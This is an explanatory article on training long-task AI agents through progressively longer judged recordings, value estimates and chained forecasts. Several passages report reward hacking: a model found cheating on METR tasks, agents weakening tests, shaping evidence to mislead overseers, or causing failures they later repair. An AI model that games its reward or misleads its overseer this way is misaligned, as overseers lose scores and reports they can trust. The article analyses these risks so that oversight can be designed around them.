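# Training AI agents for long tasks by judging progressively longer recordings of earlier agents

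## Why can an overseer not simply judge a long run?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that pursues a task through a long series of actions, such as reading files, writing code, running commands and sending messages. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes behaviour that scored well more likely. This requires a meaningful score in reasonable time, which is hard to get when a task runs for days or its results show only months later. One proposed remedy is to start with stretches of work short enough to judge, record what the trained agent does, and use those recordings and the agent's help to judge somewhat longer stretches, repeating the process as the stretches grow.

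### A 64-hour job

Suppose an agent maintains a company's software, on a job that would take a competent human engineer 64 working hours. It fixes bugs and updates libraries, and in hour 3 it changes how the billing database stores customer records. The agent's *policy* is the trained rule it uses to choose its next action, based on everything it has seen so far. A *run* is one complete attempt at the job, with every action and observation in order. The *reward* is the number the agent is trained to increase, and the *overseer* is whoever supplies it: a person, a model, or a person working with models. The overseer may judge the whole run or *segments* of it, such as hours 3 to 5. A *recording* is a stored run or segment produced by a policy from an earlier training round.

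Suppose the billing system fails in hour 50. Working out which of the agent's earlier actions deserve the blame is the problem of *credit assignment*, and how far back the blame can reach depends on the *horizon*: how far ahead the consequences of an action still affect the training signal for that action. If $r_t$ is the reward for hour $t$, an action in hour $t$ receives the signal

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+H},$$

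where $H$ is the horizon in hours. With $H = 0$, only hour 3 counts towards the score of the database change, and the failure in hour 50 leaves it untouched. With $H = 61$, everything up to hour 64 counts.

Researchers also use "horizon" for a property of the task. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it requires in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents. The software job has a long horizon in this sense regardless of how an agent is trained for it, and a developer could still train on it with $H$ set to one hour.

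### How long current agents' tasks are

Sixty-four hours is close to the edge of what agents now manage. The usual yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and it counts human time. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and security tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human $t$ hours:

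$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

At $t = h$ the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the model's "50% time horizon"; $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

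In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled that her median forecast for the end of the year had been 24 hours, with 40 hours at her 80th percentile. METR's newest measurements, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), have reached roughly 40 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to 64 hours in about two and a half months.

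The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their absolute length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the newer task set are themselves estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If an agent's tasks are lengthened by a constant factor each round, some rounds will therefore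 probably be much harder than others.

The tasks that agents can finish are shorter in the work companies actually give them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Fortune (2026) reports that in September, more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's chart, at a stricter bar of 80% success. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's real one and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the reason is probably that METR built its original tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. Maintaining a company's software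 is messier, and much of what makes it messy also makes it hard to score.

### Four obstacles

An overseer who wants to score the 64-hour run faces four separate obstacles. The run is too long to read, its result arrives too late, the overseer does not understand some of the actions, and the agent can affect the evidence. A remedy for one of these obstacles may do nothing for another.

The most obvious reason is length. Suppose the agent takes one action for every 30 seconds of the engineer's time it replaces. The run then contains 7,680 actions, and an overseer who spends 20 seconds on each needs about 43 hours to review it. Training may require thousands of runs. When METR measures a model, it filters the runs instead of having people review them all. It launches six runs on each task, around 1,000 in total, and uses language models, keyword searches and some manual checking to flag those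 that may contain cheating. Several people then review the flagged runs. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

An overseer who reads and scores one random hour of each run gets a fair estimate of how good a typical hour looks, but cannot connect a database change in hour 3 to the failure it caused in hour 50, because no single hour contains both. A recording long enough to contain both also takes longer to read. Longer recordings therefore help only if something other than an unaided person, such as an agent from an earlier round, does much of the reading.

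Using an *outcome reward*, a score based on the final result, such as whether the software works, would spare the overseer the reading but make training slow. If the agent works four times as fast as the engineer, a task that takes the engineer 64 hours takes the agent 16. Many runs can proceed in parallel, but each update to the policy has to wait for runs from the previous policy, so 1,000 successive updates take 16,000 hours, or about 22 months. With segments that take the engineer one hour, the same number of updates takes about ten days.

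Waiting until the end of a run also makes it harder to tell which actions helped. A single final score credits or blames all 7,680 actions equally, including the good ones in a failed run. As a rough model, let each of $T$ actions shift the final score by an independent random amount of typical size $\sigma$. The other actions then add noise of about $\sigma\sqrt{T}$ to the effect of any one action. Averaging over $n$ runs reduces the noise to $\sigma\sqrt{T/n}$, which matches the size of the effect only when $n$ is about $T$. Learning whether one action helped would therefore take about 7,680 runs, compared with 120 for a one-hour segment. Practical algorithms need fewer runs because they subtract a prediction of how the run was going anyway, but longer tasks still require more. Chen and colleagues find across the field that signals based only on outcomes become less informative as tasks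 lengthen, and that researchers respond by creating scores for individual steps. The successes of reinforcement learning fit this pattern too. It has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is "ill-defined or slow to confirm", as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it.

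Longer recordings are most useful here. If an agent from an earlier round made a similar database change and then worked for another 50 hours, the overseer can look up what followed and score the new agent's change immediately. The 50-hour wait happens once, when the recording is made, instead of at every update. However, the recording shows how the earlier agent handled the aftermath, and the new agent might have handled it differently.

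Even an overseer with unlimited patience may not understand what the agent did. Suppose the agent replaces an encryption routine in hour 20. The new code is short, passes every test and causes no problems that customers notice, but it has a flaw that only a specialist would spot. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when it scores their work holistically instead of by algorithm, so passing tests is weaker evidence than it looks. A person reviewing the work as a whole will catch some mistakes that the tests don't, but will miss others, particularly where the agent knows something about encryption that the reviewer does not. A longer recording helps to the extent that the mistake eventually causes a visible failure within it. If the flaw's only effect is to let in anyone who knows where to look, a 640-hour recording may reveal no more about it than a 64-hour one.

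The obvious response is to use an earlier agent as the expert reader. There is some evidence on how well models judge work when no test exists. In one of METR's newer tasks, models score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than humans. That task is very different from reviewing encryption code, where models may well be better than most people. Still, the result suggests that a model's skill at long technical tasks is a poor guide to its skill at judging them.

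The last obstacle is that the overseer relies on evidence the agent produced. The maintenance agent writes the code, and usually also some of the tests, the log messages and the summary that the overseer reads at the end. An agent that weakens a failing test can score as well as one that fixes the bug. This is called *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not want. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model had cheated on tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the time horizon came out at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR left out the cheating runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success, which is how an overseer who missed the cheating would have rewarded it. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

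Longer recordings may make it easier for an agent to mislead its overseer. The agent influences most of the evidence in them, and a longer recording leaves room for a step in hour 3 that serves only to make hour 60 look good. Training with a long enough horizon would reinforce such a step. Evidence the agent cannot influence would help, such as customers' complaints or a test suite it cannot edit.

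### The 40-year horizon

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, considered an extreme case of late results. In his deliberately simple setting, an agent takes a single action $a$, and an overseer works out a reward $R(a)$ for it. Suppose the overseer cares only about human happiness. One of the best things the agent could do may be basic science that improves cancer treatment decades from now. In principle, the overseer could reward happiness itself and let training discover that the science was worth doing, but no training procedure can learn from dependencies of arbitrary length. In Christiano's example of an agent trained with a 40-year horizon, the first data point would arrive after 40 years. Dividing the work into many steps, each with its own reward, does not help, because the step that mattered and its benefit are still 40 years apart.

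So the reward has to express what the overseer *expects* to happen. One way to write this is

$$R(a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{overseer}}\left[\,V \mid a, x\,\right],$$

where $V$ is the value the overseer places on everything that follows, $x$ is whatever the overseer has observed so far, and the average runs over the overseer's own beliefs about the future. The overseer now has two jobs, predicting what the action will lead to and deciding how good that would be. The prediction need not start from nothing. Christiano allows the overseer to let the action go ahead and watch its short-term consequences before giving the score, and any data that training could have used can go to the overseer as evidence.

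The predictions will be noisy, and the noise matters most when two actions are nearly alike. If an overseer estimates the company's costs next year under each of two similar database designs and subtracts, the result will mostly be the difference between the errors in the two estimates. Christiano suggests asking directly which of two actions is better and by how much, hoping that the error will then scale with the difference between them. This helps, but the agent can usually carry out only one of the two designs, so the overseer still has to guess how the other would have gone.

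Rewarding actions according to the consequences an overseer expects limits what the agent can learn. If the overseer wrongly believes that the new way of storing customer records is safe, training rewards the change, and more training only makes the agent better at satisfying the overseer's mistaken judgment. Christiano argues that reinforcement learning with a human overseer will produce no more than human-level reasoning about long-term consequences or about what is good. The agent can still surpass its overseer in other ways. It can write code faster, and it can propose designs the overseer would never have thought of, provided that the overseer recognises their merit on seeing them. But it gets no reward for preferring a design whose advantage only the agent can foresee.

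The argument is very hard to rebut for a 40-year horizon. It applies less strongly to 64 hours, because a developer can wait that long, though doing so has drawbacks, and the overseer has to predict only what happens after the part someone has watched. The ceiling can also be raised. Christiano suggests treating good reasoning as a short-term task that people can supervise, then running that reasoning for longer so that it reaches conclusions they could not have reached unaided. An overseer with that kind of help, and with recordings of what happened after earlier agents changed the same database, would have to guess less.

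## How would training on progressively longer recordings work, step by step?

Training on progressively longer recordings works as a loop. The loop depends on an estimate of how the rest of a job tends to turn out, which is fitted to the judged recordings. The agent trains on a segment of a job, and the estimate stands in for whatever comes after that segment.

No publication appears to describe this whole loop, but its parts have been published. *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) analyses what happens when an algorithm repeatedly measures a policy and then improves it by planning several steps ahead. In *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) trained agents over a short horizon and used recordings of another agent to estimate what would come later. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification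 Framework* (William_S, 2019) describes a loop in which several copies of a model work together to score the answers the model is learning to give, although the tasks do not get longer.

The most similar recent proposal is Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It aims to get honest forecasts from a model by using a chain of predictions about a distant event. Each prediction's score depends on the next prediction, and the last one's score depends on the event itself. Arun warns that the method is fragile if developers then train another policy against those forecasts, because the policy could learn to tamper with whatever the forecasts are about. This warning applies to the loop because it also trains a policy against forecasts.

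### The loop

To start, developers need a policy that can already do an hour of maintenance work, an overseer who can score an hour of work, and a supply of jobs, with some reserved for testing. They also need a copy of the company's systems that they can save at any moment and restore later. Let $k$ be the round number and $h$ the length, in hours, of the segments the agent trains on.

1. Train the first policy, $\pi_0$, on one-hour segments. The overseer scores each hour on its own merits.
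2. Record the current policy, $\pi_k$, on complete 64-hour jobs, and save the state of the systems every hour.
3. Judge the recordings, hour by hour in the first round and in longer segments after that.
4. Fit a value estimate, $V_k$, to the judged recordings. Given the state of a job at some hour, $V_k$ predicts the total score of the remaining hours if $\pi_k$ carries on.
5. Train the next policy, $\pi_{k+1}$, on segments of $h$ hours, and add the prediction of $V_k$ at the end of each segment to its score.
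6. Test $\pi_{k+1}$ against $\pi_k$ on complete jobs from the reserved set. If it does worse, keep $\pi_k$ and record more.
7. Lengthen $h$ and return to step 2. Stop when longer segments no longer help, or when the overseer can no longer judge them.

The loop produces a trained policy, a value estimate and an archive of judged recordings. A job's "state" is everything that affects what happens next, including the code, the database and the agent's own notes.

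The overseer cannot score every segment that step 5 produces, so developers would probably train a model to predict the overseer's scores and do most of the scoring, while the overseer checks a sample. Wei Dai, commenting on William_S's post, warns that an agent trained for a long time against any such judge will eventually stumble on an answer that scores well without being good, and training will then make that answer more likely. William_S agrees, and hopes that a judge can avoid being fooled by using more computation as the agent tries more answers. Until someone demonstrates this, it seems wise to keep each round of training short and to collect new judgments from the overseer before starting the next.

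### What the value estimate adds

In step 5, the new policy learns to maximise

$$J_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+h-1} + V_k(s_{t+h})\,\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the judged reward for hour $t$ and $s_{t+h}$ is the state of the job $h$ hours later. Here $h$ counts the current hour, so $h = 1$ corresponds to $H = 0$ in the earlier formula. Efroni and colleagues use the same objective with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which makes a reward count for a little less with every hour of delay.

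Suppose the agent can change the billing database in hour 3 either quickly or carefully. The quick change earns 8 points for the hour. The careful one earns 5 because the agent gets less done. If only that hour counts, training favours the quick change. But suppose $V_k$ predicts 40 points for the rest of the job after a quick change and 50 after a careful one. The totals are then 48 and 55, so training favours the careful change even though the agent still trains on one hour at a time.

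In the recordings, jobs with a quick change tend to go badly around hour 50. The overseer gives those hours low scores, perhaps without knowing the cause, and $V_k$ learns to predict lower totals after quick changes. Nobody has to work out that the change in hour 3 caused the failure in hour 50. The new agent's training depends on what actually happens to it for $h$ hours, and only on the prediction from $V_k$ after that.

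Sun and colleagues spread the prediction over the whole segment, which gives the agent feedback every hour. Leaving out the discount and writing rewards where they write costs, the score for each hour becomes

$$r'_t = r_t + V_k(s_{t+1}) - V_k(s_t).$$

If $V_k$ predicted 53 points before the database change, the quick version scores $8 + 40 - 53 = -5$ and the careful version scores $5 + 50 - 53 = 2$. Over a segment, the predictions in the middle cancel out, leaving the objective above minus $V_k(s_t)$. The agent's choices in that segment cannot affect $V_k(s_t)$, so the agent learns the same thing, but it gets a score each hour for whether the job's prospects improved.

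However, $V_k$ predicts the overseer's scores, which can be wrong. Suppose a quick database change the agent made in hour 3 causes the billing system to fail in hour 50, and the agent repairs it within the hour. An overseer who sees only hour 50 gives the efficient repair 9 points. The value estimate will then correctly predict that quick database changes lead to high-scoring repairs, and the agent will learn to cause failures it can fix. The overseer has to judge a segment that runs from hour 3 to hour 50 to see that the agent caused the problem. This is a reason to lengthen the judged segments, however accurate $V_k$ becomes.

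### Why each policy should improve on the last

Assume for now that $V_k$ is exact, meaning it gives the true expected score of the rest of the job if $\pi_k$ continues. The new policy is then at least as good as the old one from every state, because it could always copy the old one and departs from it only where doing so raises the expected total.

The full argument has to allow for the fact that the new policy keeps making new plans. Let $W_j(s)$ be the highest expected total from state $s$ if someone can choose the next $j$ hours of work freely and then has to hand the job back to $\pi_k$. With no free hours, $W_0 = V_k$. An extra free hour can only help, since one option is to do what $\pi_k$ would have done anyway, so $W_{j+1} \geq W_j$. The new policy carries out the first hour of the best $h$-hour plan and then plans again. This gives

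$$V_k(s_t) \;\leq\; W_h(s_t) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + W_{h-1}(s_{t+1})\right] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + W_h(s_{t+1})\right].$$

The same step applies to $W_h(s_{t+1})$, then to $W_h(s_{t+2})$, and so on until the job ends. By then the right-hand side is the sum of all the rewards the new policy earns, so the new policy's expected total is at least $V_k(s_t)$. Efroni and colleagues prove this for the general discounted case. They also show that the two policies are equally good from every state only if the old one was already the best possible.

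This is a form of *policy iteration*, an algorithm that alternates between calculating the value of the current policy and choosing, in every state, the action that looks best given those values. Here, recording and judging provide the values, and training moves the agent toward the actions that look best. The Go program AlphaGo Zero works similarly, searching several moves ahead and relying on a value estimate beyond that. But Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so AlphaGo Zero doesn't need an overseer to judge who is ahead.

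Ordinary policy iteration looks only one step ahead. If $V_k$ were exact in every round and every state, a one-hour horizon would eventually lead to the best possible policy without ever being lengthened. A longer horizon would only reduce the number of rounds needed.

Suppose ordinary maintenance earns 5 points an hour. Writing a thorough set of tests takes an hour and earns nothing, but running the tests in the next hour uncovers a serious bug and earns 12. The old policy never runs such tests, so $V_k$ gives no extra value to a job in which someone has just written them. With $h = 1$, writing the tests earns 0 points while ordinary work earns 5, so the new policy does not learn to write them. With $h = 2$, writing and running the tests earns 12 points while two hours of ordinary work earns 10, so the new policy learns to write the tests.

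With a one-hour horizon, the agent can learn to write tests a round later. If it starts from a job where the tests already exist, $\pi_{k+1}$ learns to run them, because that earns 12 points instead of 5. Then $V_{k+1}$ rates jobs with unused tests 7 points higher than jobs without tests. That outweighs the 5 points lost by spending an hour writing them, so $\pi_{k+2}$ learns to write them. But training has to include jobs where the tests already exist, and the old policy never writes any.

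Efroni and colleagues show that each round multiplies the gap between the current policy and the best one by at most $\gamma^h$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per hour, this guarantees that the gap halves within 69 rounds at $h = 1$, nine at $h = 8$ and three at $h = 32$. With an unlimited horizon, one round is enough, but that round amounts to solving the original problem. On a small planning task, intermediate values of $h$ gave the best results.

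How much computation a round needs depends on how much the developers know about the environment. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) notes that with an exact model of how every action changes the state, the computation needed to find the best first action grows only in proportion to $h$. No such model exists for a company's software and the people who use it. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so an agent has to learn from a small sample of them and can easily miss good long plans.

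### How far the horizon has to grow

In practice $V_k$ will be inexact, and Sun and colleagues worked out how far a longer horizon can make up for that. They measure the error, $\varepsilon$, against the value of the best possible policy, whereas the improvement argument requires only that $V_k$ be right about the old policy. If the old agent is mediocre, a $V_k$ that predicts its results exactly still has a large error by their measure, because the best possible policy would do much better.

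If $\varepsilon = 0$, a one-step horizon is enough, because the value estimate already contains everything worth knowing about the future. Otherwise, a policy that looks $h$ steps ahead in every state falls short of the best one by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^h}{1-\gamma^h}\,\varepsilon.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ per hour, the limit is 198 times $\varepsilon$ for a one-hour horizon, about 24 times for eight hours and about 5 times for 32 hours. A more accurate value estimate therefore allows training to cover a shorter horizon. An eight-hour horizon has the same limit as a 32-hour one if its estimate is about four and a half times as accurate.

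These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. But Sun and colleagues construct an example in which an agent with a one-step horizon does lose that much. At every step, the agent chooses between a track with no penalty and a track with a penalty of one point per step. The value estimate predicts a penalty of about half a point for both, but very slightly less for the penalized track. Since the penalty arrives only on the following step, an agent with a one-step horizon has only the estimate to choose by, and it picks the penalized track every time. With a two-step horizon, the score includes the penalty itself, and the agent avoids that track. A value estimate that ranks two database designs in the wrong order could do the same damage, even if it is only slightly wrong about each.

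Sun and colleagues also ran experiments that resemble one round of the loop. On several simulated control tasks, they trained an agent with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, recorded it, and fitted a value estimate to the recordings. They then trained a new agent from scratch, using only the value estimate and a limited horizon. They repeated each experiment 25 times with different random seeds.

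Longer horizons generally gave better results, but they did not need to cover the full task. In one task, the agent had to swing up a two-part pendulum within 200 steps and received no reward until it succeeded. Agents with horizons of 50 and 100 steps clearly beat an agent that trained on the full task without a value estimate. In harder tasks lasting 1,000 steps, such as making simulated bodies hop and swim, good performance required a horizon of about 20 to 30% of the full length, and agents with a one-step horizon learned very little. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the value estimate, since the recordings covered only a small part of what could happen. Shorter horizons also made the results vary less between training runs.

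If the same fraction held for the software job, a horizon of 13 to 19 hours would be enough. Nobody has shown that it does, and the experiments were easier than the loop because the recorded agent had already trained on the full-length task with a correct reward. Its recordings showed competent behaviour from start to finish. In the loop, the first recordings come from an agent that has trained only on single hours and may handle a 64-hour job badly. If so, its recordings would still show which mistakes do serious harm, but they would contain few examples of a job going well.

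### What to record

The accuracy of the value estimate depends on the recordings it was trained on, and the new policy will reach states that the old one never did. If $\pi_k$ never writes tests, its recordings contain no information about jobs with good tests. $V_k$ then has to extrapolate, and training will push the new policy towards states where its estimate is too high.

Developers can get around this with saved states. Partway through training $\pi_{k+1}$, they can restore the systems to the states in which its segments end and let $\pi_k$ finish the job from there. These recordings measure the value of $\pi_k$ in the states where training uses it. An engineer could also spend an hour setting up a situation that neither policy would reach, such as a company with a thorough set of tests, and then hand over to $\pi_k$.

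Developers also have to decide how long each recording should be. They could save time by recording the newest policy for eight hours and using the previous value estimate for everything after that. In another paper, Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can go wrong when training also plans ahead. If the recordings last $m$ hours, the error in the value estimate can in the worst case change by a factor of

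$$\gamma^m + \gamma^h$$

per round. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and both $m$ and $h$ at eight hours, the factor is 1.85, so the error could nearly double each round. The problem comes from relying on an out-of-date estimate at the end of each recording. Their remedy is to replace it with the value of the best $(h-1)$-step plan from that point, which the planning step has already calculated. The error then shrinks by $\gamma^h$ per round, at least if the calculations contain no noise. In a small test problem, the corrected method also performed better.

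For the software job, it is simpler to record each run to the end, because a complete run takes the agent only 16 hours and many can proceed at once. Judging the runs takes more resources than recording them.

Not every long recording is worth using. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) used the likelihood of a recording's continuation to choose the long recordings that agents working through a computer's command line could most easily learn from, which reduced the amount of training needed. When fitting $V_k$, however, developers should also keep recordings that are hard to learn from or that went badly, because the estimate has to reflect how jobs turn out on average.

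### How fast to lengthen the segments

Going from 1-hour recordings to 64-hour ones takes 63 rounds if each round adds an hour, but six if each round doubles the length (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours).

The difference in time is even larger. At four times the engineer's speed, each update takes $h/4$ hours. With 100 updates per round, the six doubling rounds take 3,150 hours (a little over four months), half of it in the final round. Adding one hour at a time would take almost six years. Training on complete jobs from the beginning, with the same 600 updates, would take about 13 months. If $V_k$ were good enough for training to stop at 16 hours, it would take about one month.

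Doubling makes the overseer's job harder, because the overseer has to go from judging 32-hour segments to judging 64-hour segments in a single round. Some doublings will also be harder than others, so it would be sensible to double the length as long as the tests go well and increase it by less when they don't.

Before lengthening the horizon, developers mainly need to test whether $V_k$ predicts the scores of recordings not used to fit it. If it predicts 50 points at hour 10 and such jobs score 35 on average, they need better recordings around that point. They also need to check whether the overseer judges the longer segments accurately, which they could do by paying an expert to review a few segments in full and comparing the scores. A failure on this second test is more serious, because a longer horizon would train the agent harder on judgments that are already wrong.

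There is also a gentler way to lengthen the horizon. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a method that blends many horizons instead of choosing one. A parameter $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 controls the blend, and each additional hour of horizon gets $\kappa$ times the weight of the one before. The average horizon is $1/(1-\kappa)$ hours, so $\kappa = 0.5$ gives two hours and $\kappa = 0.75$ gives four. Developers could raise $\kappa$ by small amounts and avoid sudden jumps. In practice this means training with a steeper discount, $\kappa\gamma$, and adding a share of the value estimate to the reward for every hour:

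$$r_t + (1-\kappa)\,\gamma\,V_k(s_{t+1}).$$

The drawback is that a blended horizon has no fixed end, so some of the training signal comes from hours beyond the longest segment the overseer has learned to judge.

Training on longer recordings may also stop improving the agent well before 64 hours. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* found that agents became more reliable with longer supervision up to an intermediate length, after which the gains levelled off. If the reserved test jobs show the same pattern, the most efficient choice is to keep the shorter horizon and put the remaining effort into a better value estimate.

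### Judging a 64-hour recording in pieces

Someone still has to judge the longer segments. One way is to build the judgment up as a binary tree. Overseers judge each hour separately, and write down a score and a short note about what happened. These are the 64 *leaves*. Another judgment then joins hours 1 and 2, another joins hours 3 and 4, and so on, producing 32 judgments of two-hour segments. Joining those in pairs gives 16 judgments of four-hour segments, and the process continues until one judgment covers the whole run. That takes

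$$32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63$$

joins, in six levels. Each doubling of the segment length adds one level, so the tree fits the doubling schedule neatly.

Reading the 64 leaves takes 43 hours, the same as reading the run from start to finish, but 64 people could read them in 40 minutes. If each join takes ten minutes, the joins add only another hour. The loop also requires new recordings each time the policy changes. Judging one complete run at each segment length from 1 hour to 64 takes 448 leaf judgments and 321 joins, and a useful value estimate needs many runs, so earlier agents would have to do most of this work.

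Whoever makes a join works from two scores and two notes, and can miss anything the notes leave out. Suppose the database change in hour 3 drops the time zone from payment dates. The tests pass, and the note reads "moved customer records to new format". In hour 50, the billing system charges some late-night customers on the wrong day, and the agent patches it. The note for that hour reads "fixed billing dates". Each note is a fair summary of its hour, but someone reading both would not learn that the agent caused the problem it fixed.

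Details in a good note may still be lost in later joins. Hours 3 and 50 lie in different halves of the run, so they meet only at the final join. Before then, each detail must be kept in the original note and five further summaries. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail from hour 3 reaches the final join 53% of the time, and both details reach it only 28% of the time. The distance between two events matters less than where the tree divides them. Hours 32 and 33 are adjacent, but they also meet only at the final join.

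Scores lose information too. The quick database change earned 8 points and the repair earned 9, for a total of 17, although the company would have been better off without either. A join that only adds scores would repeat this mistake at every level, so the overseer has to be able to overrule the scores, for example by taking 15 points off the combined segment. Training can subtract those points from the reward at the end of the segment, and they will count against the database change as long as the horizon reaches back to hour 3.

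Dividing the run by subject instead of by time would help. One segment could contain the database change and every later action that touched the same records, which would put hours 3 and 50 side by side at the first join. Letting the overseer search the original recording during a join would also help. An overseer who reads "fixed billing dates" could look up every earlier change to the billing dates and find the one from hour 3 in a minute or two. But the overseer has to think of searching, and nothing in the note about hour 50 suggests that the agent was to blame.

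## Can a chain of short judgments stand in for a distant outcome?

A chain of short judgments can stand in for a distant outcome if developers eventually score the last judgment against the real result, and if errors don't grow much as they pass from later judgments to earlier ones. Suppose the company wants to know whether its new billing database will still work properly in a year. A model can forecast this every month, and developers can score each forecast a month later against the next one, except for the final forecast, which they score against the real result.

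### Temporal difference learning

Researchers call this *temporal difference learning*, or TD learning. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) explains it with the example of a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. The conventional method is to wait until Saturday and compare every forecast with the weather, whereas TD learning compares each day's forecast with the next day's. If the forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, TD learning raises the forecast for days like Monday straight away.

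For an agent at work, the update rule is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\right],$$

where $s$ is the current state of the job, $s'$ is the next state, $r$ is the reward earned in between, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ sets how far one update moves the estimate. In the rain example, $r = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ Monday's forecast moves from 50% to 52.5%. The quantity in brackets is the *TD error*. Without a discount, it is also the hourly score $r'_t$ that rewarded the agent for improving a job's prospects. There it trained the policy, and here it trains the estimate.

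Learning from a forecast can make better use of limited experience than waiting for the real result. In Sutton's example, a new board game position leads to a familiar one that loses 90% of the time, but this time the player gets lucky and wins. A method that learns only from results would rate the new position as good, while TD learning rates it as bad because it led to a position that usually loses. Similarly, if jobs with a corrupted backup usually end badly, TD learning can give a low rating to whatever corrupted the backup, even in a job that happened to end well.

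The drawback is that the real result is slow to affect the early forecasts. If each forecast is corrected only toward the next hour's, the first run corrects the forecast for hour 64, the second run can correct hour 63, and so on. Sutton's method uses each change in the forecast to correct the earlier forecasts too, multiplying the correction by $\lambda$ for every step back. With $\lambda = 0$, only the latest forecast changes. With $\lambda = 1$ and a linear forecasting model, the total correction over a run is the same as if every forecast had been corrected directly toward the real result. Even with $\lambda = 0.9$, a correction that starts in hour 50 reaches hour 3 at only 0.7% of its full strength.

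### Forecasting the next forecast

Recursive forecasting, which Arun proposed in April 2026, uses the same kind of chain on a model that may already be able to make good long-range forecasts. Suppose developers train a model on forecasts that resolve within a month and grade its longer-range forecasts on how convincing they look. If they then ask about an election three months away, the model may give a convincing answer even though it could have given a more accurate one.

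The proposal targets models that care mainly about scoring well in the near future. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses the term "fitness-seeking" for misaligned motivations that centre on performing well in training and evaluations. If the model cares about something else, such as pleasing whoever is asking, Arun does not expect recursive forecasting to help.

On 7 October, the model forecasts the result of an election on 7 November. On 7 September it predicts its October forecast, and on 7 August it predicts its September forecast. Suppose it gives a candidate chances of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75, and the candidate wins.

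| Date of forecast | Forecast | Scored against | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0.60 | September's 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 7 September | 0.70 | October's 0.75 | 0.0025 |
| 7 October | 0.75 | the result, 1 | 0.0625 |

If the developers had scored the August forecast directly against the result, they would have had to wait until November and would have found an error of 0.16. Using the chain, they can score it in September, and the error is 0.01.

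If the forecasts are honest, the errors in the chain add up, on average, to the direct error. Each revision then reflects only unpredictable news, so revisions are as likely to cancel out as to reinforce each other. Here the chain's errors add up to 0.075, less than half the direct error of 0.16, because every revision was upward. That can easily happen in one election. If it kept happening across hundreds of questions, the developers would know that the early forecasts were too cautious.

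### Why an honest forecast should score best

The argument starts at the end of the chain. Let $q$ be the candidate's chance of winning, given everything the model knows in October. If it forecasts $p$, its expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. The best October forecast is therefore the honest one.

In September, the model's best forecast is the average of what it might say in October. Suppose a debate is coming up, and a good night for the candidate would raise the October forecast to 0.9 while a bad one would lower it to 0.5. If both are equally likely, the best September forecast is 0.7, which is also the candidate's honest chance of winning as seen in September. In general, with $X = 1$ if the candidate wins and 0 otherwise,

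$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{October}]\;\big|\;\text{September}\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{September}].$$

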